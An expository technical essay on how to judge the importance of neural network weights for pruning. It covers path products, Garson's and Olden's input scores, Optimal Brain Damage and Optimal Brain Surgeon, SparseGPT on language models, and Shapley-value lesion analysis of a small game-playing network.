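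More generally, rescaling a ReLU unit minimizes the penalty when the squared incoming weights (including the bias, if it is penalized) and the squared outgoing weights have the same sum. In a set of separate two-weight chains balanced this way, chains with larger-magnitude weights have larger products, and so larger effects for equal positive inputs. Batch normalization weakens this argument, because weight decay can shrink the weights before a normalized unit without the weights after it growing to compensate.

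### Importance scores that survive rescaling

One way to remove the arbitrary scale is to multiply the weights along a path, a chain of connections from an input to an output. In the example, the product is 2 before and after rescaling. For every hidden unit on a path, rescaling multiplies the incoming weight by a and the outgoing weight by 1/a, so the two factors cancel.

Neyshabur and colleagues collect these products in a "path vector" and measure its overall size, the path norm. They relate this norm to weight magnitudes by taking the size of each unit's vector of incoming weights and finding the largest in the network. The path norm equals the lowest value that this maximum can reach under rescaling, raised to the power of the network's depth.

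Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, turn path products into a score for single weights:

Path-magnitude of w = sum of |path product| over all paths through w

In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the path-magnitude of a weight into a hidden unit is its absolute value times the sum of the absolute values of that unit's outgoing weights. Gonon and colleagues prove that deleting a weight changes the output by at most its path-magnitude times the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input value. Unlike magnitude alone, path-magnitude therefore limits how much deleting a weight can change the network's output.

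Computing each path product separately would be infeasible. ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, has on the order of 10⁵³ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026). *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) still describes the full list of products as a problem for large networks. However, the score needs only sums of absolute products, which can be computed by running a modified version of the network. In a plain ReLU network without biases, if every weight is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to 1, the outputs add up to the sum of the absolute products over all paths. Gonon and colleagues computed the scores of all the weights in ResNet-18 in 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the weights' magnitudes.

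They then trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and deleted between 10% and 80% of its weights, using either magnitude or path-magnitude to choose which. They reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, and both scores led to the same accuracy. When they randomly rescaled the network before deleting weights, selecting by magnitude picked out different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while selecting by path-magnitude picked out the same ones. These results suggest that ordinary training had left the magnitudes on a usable scale, and show that rescaling makes them unusable even though it doesn't change the network's behaviour.

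Path-magnitude uses no data, so it can give a high score to a path that is never active. Other scores combine weight size with a measure of sensitivity. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) does this with Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a weight alters the model's predicted probabilities. The paper calls magnitude pruning "the correct geometric measure evaluated in the wrong metric". When rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, adding the same small amount to it has a tenth of the effect, so its size times this sensitivity stays the same.

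Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, scores each unit by multiplying the variance of its activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The same product gives an input's share of the variance in a linear unit with independent inputs. Rescaling multiplies the variance by a² and divides the squared weights by a², so the score doesn't change. Asiaee compared this score with a method that keeps the units whose activations vary most, using rescaling factors from 0.01 to 100. He measured overlap as the number of units kept both before and after rescaling, divided by the number kept at least once. The overlap was 0.35 for the variance method, about what random selection would give, and 1 for his score.

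In a separate test on an image model, however, accuracy after retraining was within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% for every method, including choosing the units to remove at random. Retraining can repair so much of the damage that accuracy afterwards is a poor measure of which units mattered before.

### Garson's and Olden's scores for inputs

Decades before this work on rescaling, researchers multiplied weights along paths to find out which inputs a network relied on. They often used networks with one hidden layer and one output. Call the weight from input i to hidden unit j wᵢⱼ, and the weight from that unit to the output vⱼ. Olden's connection-weight score adds the products with their signs:

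Olden score of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Garson's algorithm uses absolute values and divides each product by the total for its hidden unit. With H hidden units, the share of input i is

Garson share of input i = (1/H) Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ| )

where k runs over all the inputs. This is the version in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the source code of a package for the programming language R. The factor |vⱼ| appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

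Garson share of input i = (1/H) Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ| )

A hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 therefore counts as much as one with an outgoing weight of 100. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a biochemistry study that used several of these scores, lists the missing output weight as a drawback of the original algorithm.

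The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in a small network where paths cancel. It has two inputs, two ReLU units A and B, and no biases.

| | To unit A | To unit B |
|---|---|---|
| From the first input, x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| From the second input, x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight from the unit to the output | 1 | −1 |

For positive inputs, the output is (3x₁ + x₂) − 3x₁ = x₂, so the first input has no effect. Its path products, 3 and −3, sum to an Olden score of 0, while the second input has a score of 1. Garson's algorithm gives the first input three quarters of unit A and all of unit B, for an average of 87.5%. The second input, which alone determines the output, gets the remaining 12.5%.

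The individual connections from the first input still affect the output. With both inputs at 1, deleting the connection from x₁ to B raises the output from 1 to 4, while deleting both of x₁'s connections leaves it at 1. A connection can therefore have a large causal influence even when its input has none, so a method for scoring inputs may not work for scoring weights.

Some versions of Garson's algorithm keep the output weight. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* converts each hidden unit's incoming weights to shares, then averages the shares across units, weighting each unit by |vⱼ|. This reintroduces the scale problem. Dividing B's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the example network's output, but it raises the first input's share from 87.5% to 97.7%. Normalizing only once, by the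 sum of absolute products over the whole network, would keep the output weights, and rescaling wouldn't change the shares. The first input would still get 86%, because absolute values can't cancel.

### Tests against a known answer

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data with relationships they had defined themselves, so they could compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. A comparison of eight methods the year before had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Only the connection weights method consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's algorithm, then the most widely used method in ecology, performed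 worst.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, got the opposite result. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws, and in his simulation Garson's algorithm was preferable to connection weights in every sample. The conflicting results suggest that the better method depends on the simulated data and on how true importance is defined. For instance, if an input raises the output over part of its range and lowers it over another, its signed products may cancel while its absolute products do not.

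Both simulations also test the scoring method and the network's training together. The known answer describes the process that generated the data, but the scores describe the trained network. If the network learned something other than that process, a method can describe the network correctly and still get the ranking wrong. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors*, which uses connection weights to rank genes, acknowledges that no method for estimating input importance is a gold standard.

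The best argument for Olden's connection weight score is that it is exact in a linear network. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows that with linear units in both layers, multiplying the two weight matrices gives the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, so the score equals the change in the output when the input rises by one. Mendez and colleagues also applied the score to sigmoid networks trained on measurements of small molecules in biological samples. It picked out a similar set of molecules to a standard linear method, which is reassuring but shows only that the two methods agree.

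Rescaling does not change the score, and neither do the sign flips of a tanh unit. The score also shows whether an input raises or lowers the output. *Connection Weight method for neural network variable importance*, the documentation of another R function, describes how to extend it to deeper networks through further matrix multiplication. Like Garson's algorithm, it needs only the weights of a trained network. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* says the key advantage of Garson's method, which researchers were still using in 2026, is that it requires no extra training.

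### Where path products fail

Outside linear networks, the effect of a small change in an input also depends on the slope of every unit along each path. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, it is

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × f′(zⱼ) × vⱼ

Olden's score leaves out the slope f′(zⱼ), so it gives the right proportions at a particular input only if the slopes are equal or their differences balance out. Saturation can make the slopes very unequal. With a sigmoid, a path whose weights multiply to 10, through a unit whose summed input is 10, multiplies a small change in the input by only 0.00045. A path whose weights multiply to 1, through a unit whose summed input is 0, multiplies it by 0.25, which is over 500 times as much.

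Since a ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, a small change in an input to a ReLU network changes the output by exactly that amount times the sum of the weight products along the paths whose units are all active. Olden's score also includes the inactive paths. In the small network above, with x₂ fixed at 1, the output is 1 when x₁ is 1 and 0 when x₁ is −1, because the negative value turns both units off. Yet the Olden score of x₁ is 0. An even simpler network computes the absolute value of its only input by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The path products are 1 and −1, so the Olden score is again 0.

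Correlated inputs make Olden scores harder to interpret, even in a linear network. Suppose two inputs are equal in every training example, and the right answer is their sum. A network with Olden scores of 1 and 1 is correct on all the examples, but so is one with scores of 2 and 0, or 101 and −99. Each pair correctly describes how that network's output changes if one input changes and the other stays fixed. The training examples never include such a change, so they don't determine which pair training will produce, and the scores can't show how much each input mattered in the process that generated the data.

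Intervening on the inputs avoids the problem of slopes but not the problem of correlation. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) randomizes each input in turn and measures how much it contributes to the network's predictive ability. The network runs with its actual activation functions, so saturated units and inactive paths have their real effect. In the example with two identical inputs, randomizing the second would not affect the network with scores of 2 and 0, but it would ruin the predictions of the network with scores of 101 and −99.

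## Deleting weights by estimated damage: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Path products depend only on the weights, not on the data. Another score, saliency, estimates how much deleting a weight would raise the loss. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla showed in *Optimal Brain Damage* how to calculate saliency for every weight in a network at once. They wanted to move beyond the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency".

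### From the loss to a score

The direct way to measure saliency is to delete each weight in turn and run the network on all the training examples again. Le Cun and colleagues considered this far too laborious even for their own network, which had 2,578 adjustable weights. They used a Taylor expansion instead, which predicts a function's value at nearby points from its derivatives at one point. If each weight wᵢ changes by δᵢ, then

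change in loss = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. The curvature hᵢᵢ is how fast that slope changes as weight i changes, and the interaction hᵢⱼ is how fast it changes as weight j changes. The h values form the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column per weight. For 2,578 weights, it has more than 6.5 million entries.

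Three approximations reduce the expansion to something easy to compute. The extremal approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope gᵢ is zero. The diagonal approximation drops the interactions, so the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. The quadratic approximation drops the higher-order terms. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the one remaining term gives

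s = h w² / 2

where h is the loss's curvature in that weight.

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.01 × 4 / 2 = 0.02. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 4 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.5 first, although by this estimate deleting it does 25 times as much damage as deleting the weight of 2. Because the larger weight is four times the size of the smaller one, it would have the higher saliency if its curvature were more than a sixteenth of the smaller weight's. Here its curvature is only one four-hundredth of the smaller weight's.

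The diagonal approximation adds no error when a single weight is deleted and the others stay fixed, because each interaction term multiplies the changes in two different weights, and at least one of those changes is zero. The approximation matters when many weights are deleted at once or when the remaining weights can change. Like path products, saliency doesn't change when ReLU units are rescaled.

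### What determines the curvature

For a weight that carries an input x into a unit with summed input z, Le Cun and colleagues compute h as the average, over the training examples, of

x² × (curvature of the loss with respect to z)

For an output unit with activation y, target d and squared error (d − y)², the curvature with respect to z is

2f′(z)² − 2(d − y)f″(z)

where f″ is the rate at which the slope of the activation function changes. The second part disappears when the output matches the target. Dropping it altogether is a common simplification, and it guarantees that no curvature comes out negative. For hidden units, the calculation works backwards from the output layer, much as the calculation of the slopes does, and takes about as long.

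The result is easiest to read in a small network. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, write it out for one hidden layer of tanh units feeding a linear output, with a loss of half the mean squared error. If w is the weight from an input to a hidden unit and W the weight from that unit to the output, then

s = ½ × w² × W² × average of f′(z)²x²

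The saliency of a weight therefore depends on the square of its input's activity and the square of the activation function's slope. A large weight has a low saliency if its input is usually close to zero, if the unit it feeds is usually saturated, or if the next weight along the path is small.

In a single linear unit with squared error, the saliency is w² times the mean of x², which is the average square of the contribution wx that deletion removes. The connection described earlier with a weight of 0.1 and inputs near 100 has a saliency of about 100. The one with a weight of 5, whose inputs have a mean and standard deviation of 0.1, has a saliency of 0.5.

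### The digit network

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that recognized handwritten digits from US zip codes and some printed digits. They trained it on about 9,300 examples and kept 3,350 for testing. The network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 adjustable weights, because groups of connections shared a single weight. The curvature of a shared weight is the sum of the curvatures for all its connections, so a small weight that many connections share can have a high saliency. Magnitude may therefore have been a worse guide here than in a network without sharing.

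Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Deleting them at random raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same plot. Optimal Brain Damage also compares the actual loss with the loss predicted by summing the saliencies of the deleted weights. The two agreed well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted. The paper attributes this to interactions between the many deleted weights and to higher-order terms, which matter more when the deleted weights are larger, as they were by then.

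The full Optimal Brain Damage procedure repeatedly trains the network, computes the saliencies and deletes some of the weights with the lowest saliencies. With retraining, it deleted about 1,500 weights, or 60%, and the error on both the training and the test examples stayed almost the same.

They also used the saliency scores to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 weights. Charts of the scores showed that several large groups of weights were expendable, and the researchers removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error became ten times as large on the training set and 50% larger on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Whether those weights mattered therefore depends on whether importance is measured by squared error or by classification errors.

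### Where the estimate fails

Saliency estimates the effect of deleting a weight using only the loss's slope and curvature at the weight's current value, which is a problem when a unit is saturated. For the sigmoid unit with one input of 1 and no bias, if the target equals the current output, the loss starts at zero and the saliency is (w × f′(w))². This peaks at a weight of about 1.54, as does the effect of a small proportional change in the weight.

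| Weight | Saliency | Actual rise in squared error after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.250 |

The estimate is close for the weight of 0.5 but too low by a factor of more than a million for the weight of 10. As a result, magnitude ranks the three weights correctly, but saliency does not. Gorodkin and colleagues knew of the problem and, in their experiments, set the targets of tanh outputs at ±0.9 instead of ±1 to keep the units from saturating.

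Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, object that a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and removing a weight is often not a small change. They compared the saliencies in a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs with the actual rise in error from deleting each weight. Before any pruning, low saliencies predicted the damage reasonably well. After they had pruned part of the network, the match was worse, even though they had retrained it and recomputed the saliencies, and deleting some low-saliency weights did much more damage than deleting weights with higher saliency. They regard the extremal approximation, which assumes the slopes are zero, as a smaller problem. Training often stops before the slopes reach zero, but one can keep the slope term in the formula.

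Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, did this on three image classifiers and also varied the number of steps. When they used the original formula to delete all the chosen weights in one step, the loss diverged in all five runs. Spreading the deletions over as many as 140 steps, and recomputing the scores at each step, drastically reduced the damage. With the deletions spread out, scores based on the loss preserved it better than magnitude did. A simpler score, the absolute value of the weight times its slope, did about as well as the version with curvature.

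However, the networks whose loss rose least after pruning were not necessarily the best after retraining. Saliency estimates only a weight's effect on the current loss, not its usefulness to a network that will continue training.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, removed the diagonal approximation. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and at the same time adjusts all the others to limit the damage. It looks for the changes δ that set weight i to zero with the smallest rise in loss:

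minimize ½ δᵀHδ, subject to δᵢ = −wᵢ

The expression δᵀHδ stands for the sum of hⱼₖδⱼδₖ over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself. To solve the problem, one adds the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative to zero. This gives Hδ = −λeᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so δ = −λH⁻¹eᵢ. For the change in weight i to equal −wᵢ, λ must be wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Substituting back gives the changes to make and the saliency:

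δ = −(wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ

sᵢ = wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

If the weights don't interact, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is 1/h and the formula reduces to the one in Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise, the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is never higher than the Optimal Brain Damage saliency and can be far lower, because it measures the damage that remains after the other weights are adjusted to reduce it as much as possible.

If the linear unit with two independent inputs also has a bias that is free to adjust, a weight's saliency becomes w² times the variance of its input x, instead of w² times the mean of x².

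| Connection | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1, inputs near 100 (standard deviation 0.5) | 100 | 0.0025 |
| w = 5, inputs near 0.1 (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Deleting the first connection lowers the output by about 10 on every example, and raising the bias by 10 makes up for nearly all of it. Optimal Brain Damage scores the loss of the contribution, while Optimal Brain Surgeon scores only the part that adjusting the other parameters cannot replace. The two methods therefore disagree in the same way as deletion and variance share. If two inputs are always equal, adjusting the weight on one fully compensates for deleting the connection from the other, so the damage after adjustment is zero.

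Inverting a large matrix directly takes a lot of computation. Hassibi and Stork approximate the Hessian by a sum of one simple term per training example and update the inverse as they add each term, so they need only one pass through the data. Storing the matrix is still a problem, because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Reed and Marks point out that a network with 671 weights needs about 449,000 entries. A language model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹.

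### Three methods and three different weights

Hassibi and Stork's best-known example is a network for XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, with nine weights including a bias for each hidden and output unit. They trained it until the error was zero, then used each method to choose one weight to delete.

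| Method | Weight deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Bias of the output unit | Retraining cannot bring the error to zero |
| Optimal Brain Damage | From the second input to the second hidden unit | Retraining cannot bring the error to zero |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Bias of the second hidden unit | Zero error after the method adjusts the other weights, with no retraining |

In further training runs from other starting weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon always selected a weight that the network could do without, while magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage did so only sometimes.

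When one weight is deleted and the others are left unchanged, interactions between weights don't contribute to the change in loss, so deleting the weight Optimal Brain Damage chose should have raised the loss least, up to higher-order terms. It was still the wrong choice, because the eight remaining weights could not be retrained to solve the task. In a network this small, almost every weight is needed, and one bad deletion can leave it unable to learn the task. Larger networks can usually tolerate more bad deletions.

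Hassibi and Stork then tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on the MONK's problems, three standard classification tasks, using networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay. It reduced the number of weights from 58 to 14 on the first problem, from 39 to 15 on the second and from 39 to 4 on the third, with no change in training or test accuracy. Since the comparison is with the unpruned networks, we can't tell from these results how many of the dispensable weights magnitude pruning would have found. In a larger test, on the text-to-speech task NETtalk, they cut a network from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining along the way, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

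In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compare the two saliency methods directly. On an artificial classification task with a 64-weight network, the test error fell steadily under Optimal Brain Surgeon until 22 weights had been deleted. Under Optimal Brain Damage, with 60 rounds of retraining after each deletion, the error moved erratically and tended to rise. They think the retraining made the network fit the noise in the training examples again. After about 24 deletions, Optimal Brain Surgeon also did badly, possibly because the quadratic approximation no longer held. The follow-up also gives 16 weights instead of 15 for the second MONK's problem.

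The Optimal Brain Surgeon paper also tested a version that needs less computation because it keeps only part of the inverse Hessian. This version left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, roughly two to three times as many as the full method, which suggests that many of the interactions between weights matter.

Hassibi and Stork call it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair many wrong deletions. Their results on an XOR network support this claim, but Laurent and colleagues' results on far larger image classifiers do not clearly support it. How much a wrong deletion harms a network probably depends on how many spare weights the network has.

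### When magnitude is the right score

Magnitude and saliency rank the weights in the same order if the loss has the same curvature h in every weight, because the saliency hw²/2 is then a constant multiple of w². Equal curvature is enough when one weight is deleted and the others stay fixed. When several are deleted together, the interactions between them must also be zero. The total damage is then h/2 times the sum of the squares of the deleted weights, so deleting the smallest ones minimizes it. If the other weights can adjust, the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian must be equal instead.

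If the Hessian has equal curvatures and no interactions, ranking weights by estimated damage gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork say that magnitude pruning assumes such a Hessian, while Optimal Brain Damage assumes only that there are no interactions. They found strong interactions in every network they examined. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to the components of a weight matrix instead of its entries. There too, the score depends only on size when the Hessian is close to the identity matrix.

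These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if the curvature h differs between weights, magnitude ranks them in the same order as estimated damage as long as hw² rises with |w|. If curvature varies by a factor of two across a network and weights vary by a factor of a hundred, the two rankings agree on most pairs of weights.

In their experiments, Laurent and colleagues discourage large steps by adding a penalty of λw²/2 to each saliency, which turns it into (h + λ)w²/2. As λ grows, differences in the curvature h matter less, and the ranking approaches the ranking by magnitude. Magnitude pruning can therefore be seen as the extreme option for someone who does not trust the curvature estimates at all.

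Gorodkin and colleagues give a partial justification of magnitude for networks with one hidden layer. In their formula, the average of f′(z)²x² could in principle differ for every weight. They assume that all inputs come from the same distribution, independently of one another, and that the trained weights are normally distributed around zero. With enough training examples, the average is then nearly the same for every weight into the hidden layer, and the saliency becomes

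s = w² × W² × constant

The saliency of a weight W from a hidden unit to the output is proportional to W² alone, so ranking the output layer's weights by magnitude gives the same order as ranking them by saliency. In the first layer, getting the saliency order requires ranking each weight w by |w × W|, the absolute product of the two weights along its path. In a network with one output, this is the weight's path-magnitude, and computing it requires no second derivatives.

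To check the assumptions, they trained a network with 10 inputs and 40 hidden units to tell whether each of 79 strings of ten binary values contained two or three separate runs of +1. The trained weights were close to normally distributed, and the spread of the saliencies matched the prediction. They did not prune this network, so the experiment supports the assumption about the distribution of weights more than it supports the ranking. The assumption that all inputs have a common scale fails for inputs like 100 and 0.1.

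### Saliency in language models

According to *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), most methods that prune a language model in a single step still follow Optimal Brain Damage in using an easily computed proxy for the damage to decide which weights matter. The size of the Hessian had been the obstacle to using Optimal Brain Surgeon on large networks. *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) made the method practical for modern image classifiers by estimating the Hessian from the gradients on a few hundred examples and keeping only blocks along its diagonal. In tests on three layers of a small classifier, the predicted loss was close to the actual loss along the direction of pruning half the layer's weights. Singh and Alistarh also found that keeping only the diagonal can be surprisingly inaccurate.

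*Optimal Brain Compression* (2022) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to one layer at a time and measures damage as the squared change in that layer's output, instead of the change in the model's loss. The output, taken before the activation function, is linear in the layer's weights, so this error is exactly quadratic. Before pruning, the error is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is also zero. The formula is therefore exact for the effect of each deletion on the layer's output, but the effect on the model's loss can be different.

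*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the layer-by-layer method fast enough to prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one processor. It goes through the columns of a weight matrix from left to right, deletes the weights with the lowest saliency in each group of 128 columns, and adjusts the weights in the columns further to the right. All the weights in a column carry the same input to different units, so they have the same [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, and ranking them by saliency is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

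Deleting half the weights of the largest OPT model with SparseGPT slightly lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.35 to 8.21. Magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. But SparseGPT both chooses weights differently and adjusts the ones that remain, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. Results for three smaller models help separate them because they include AdaPrune, which chooses weights by magnitude and then adjusts the rest.

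| OPT model, half the weights deleted | Intact | Magnitude | Magnitude, then adjustment (AdaPrune) | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 27.7 | 193 | 58.7 | 36.9 |
| 350 million weights | 22.0 | 97.8 | 48.5 | 31.6 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 14.6 | about 17,000 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

Much of the damage from magnitude pruning comes from leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Adjusting them removes most of the damage, and nearly all of it in the largest of the three models. SparseGPT still does better than AdaPrune because it chooses better weights to delete and adjusts the rest more exactly.

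More recent work refines both of the original methods. In *ROSE*, Su and Wang (2026) found that the order of deletion matters in SparseGPT, because fewer weights remain to compensate for the later deletions. With 80% of a LLaMA model's weights removed, deleting the groups with the highest expected damage first lowered perplexity from 203 to 172, compared with 6.14 for the intact model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) returns to the simpler score hw²/2 and takes the curvatures from squared slopes that the training program already stores, so the scores require almost no extra computation.

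Pruning software can score weights by magnitude or by estimated damage. NVIDIA's *weight_sparsity* documentation lists a module for magnitude and another for SparseGPT. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* also lists SparseGPT, but includes a warning that the library no longer supports models with deleted weights because hardware support and user interest were lacking. The library still supports GPTQ, which rounds weights to fewer digits and, like SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error.

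## Cutting one connection or many in a small game-playing network

Weights interact, so deleting two of them can do much more or much less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for these interactions, and in a small network researchers can measure them directly by cutting connections in many combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The two neuroscientists wanted to test a standard method for learning what a part of the brain does, which is to damage it and see what goes wrong.

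### A redundant pair and the Shapley value

Suppose a network has three connections, A, B and C. It scores 100 points as long as A or B is intact and 0 points otherwise, and C makes no difference. Cutting any one of the three leaves the score at 100, so single cuts can't distinguish A and B from C. Cutting A and B together lowers the score to 0.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. To apply it to a network, one starts with every connection cut, restores them one at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. A connection's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

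γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the n! orders in which the n connections can be restored, so three connections have six orders. S is the set of connections restored before connection i, and v is the score.

| Order of restoring | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
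| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Interchangeable connections get equal values, and a connection that never changes the score gets zero. The values add up to the intact network's score minus its score with every connection cut.

A saturated unit has the same kind of redundancy. A sigmoid unit with no bias, three inputs of 1, and weights of 10, 10 and 0.1 has an output of almost exactly 1. Cutting either large weight lowers the output by only 0.00004, but cutting both lowers it to 0.525. With no connections the output is 0.5, and the Shapley values divide the remaining 0.5 into 0.246 for each large weight and 0.008 for the small one. Cutting one connection at a time would therefore miss that the two large weights produce nearly all of the effect.

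### Evolving the network and cutting it

Fakhar and Hilgetag used NEAT instead of gradient descent. NEAT is an evolutionary algorithm that randomly changes both the weights and the wiring and keeps the networks that score best. They ran it 32 times, with 128 networks in each generation, and chose the best network from all the runs.

A separate network compresses each frame of the game into six numbers. The evolved network receives these numbers for two frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is moving. It has 19 neurons, including 12 input neurons and six output neurons, one for each possible action. There are 51 connections between neurons, some of which form loops.

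Evolution also selected the activation functions, so they differ from neuron to neuron. Neuron 0, for example, takes the largest of its weighted inputs instead of their sum and passes it through a sigmoid with a bias of −0.9. Two weights of the same size can therefore have very different effects, depending on which neurons they feed.

The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When Fakhar and Hilgetag shuffled the weights among the connections, the score fell to 129. Shuffling keeps the same set of magnitudes, so the network's performance depended on where the large weights were. Fakhar and Hilgetag did not compare the size of each weight with its connection's contribution, so they did not directly test whether larger weights matter more.

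They first cut each connection on its own and, separately, silenced each neuron by cutting all its connections. The network played 512 rounds of 16 games with each of these lesions. There are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of cuts to the 51 connections, so they then estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the connections and another 1,000 of the neurons. This required testing about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

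### Two rankings of the same parts

The two methods agreed on the most important connection but disagreed about the neurons. Negative numbers in the table refer to input neurons.

| | Single lesions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that lower the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | Loop from neuron 0 to itself | Loop from neuron 0 to itself |
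| Connection from −4 to 0 | Almost no effect | Large negative value |

Cutting the loop from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single cut. But silencing neuron 0, which removes the loop along with ten other connections, did no harm.

Neuron 0 stands for the action of doing nothing. Input −4 excites this neuron, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive, and the network does nothing so often that its score collapses. Cutting the connection from −4 as well removes the excitation, and the score recovers.

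| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop on neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
| Cut | Intact | Normal |
| Intact | Cut | Poor |
| Cut | Cut | Normal |

Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. They first described it in cats, where a second brain lesion partly reversed the damage from the first.

We can calculate Shapley values for a simplified version with only these two connections, counting normal play as 1 and poor play as 0. Restoring the loop first changes nothing, while restoring it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is 0.5. Restoring the connection from −4 first lowers the score from 1 to 0, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. The two values add up to zero because the network plays as well without both connections as with both. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have removed the exciting input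 instead of adding a loop to counteract it.

They also measured how pairs of connections interact by taking the pair's joint contribution and subtracting what each contributes when the other is cut. This pair had the strongest positive interaction, which they call synergy. In the simplified version, the calculation is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1. The result is positive because the connection from −4 does harm when the loop is missing, not because having both is beneficial.

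Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking and that Shapley values are more accurate, but which ranking is better depends on the question. Cutting the connection from −4 has almost no effect on the intact network. Its Shapley value is negative because of its effect in networks that other cuts have already damaged. In a random order, half of the other connections are missing on average when a given connection is restored, so Shapley values largely describe networks very different from the intact one. Single lesions give the right answer for someone who plans to remove one connection, but they can be badly misleading for someone who plans to remove many.

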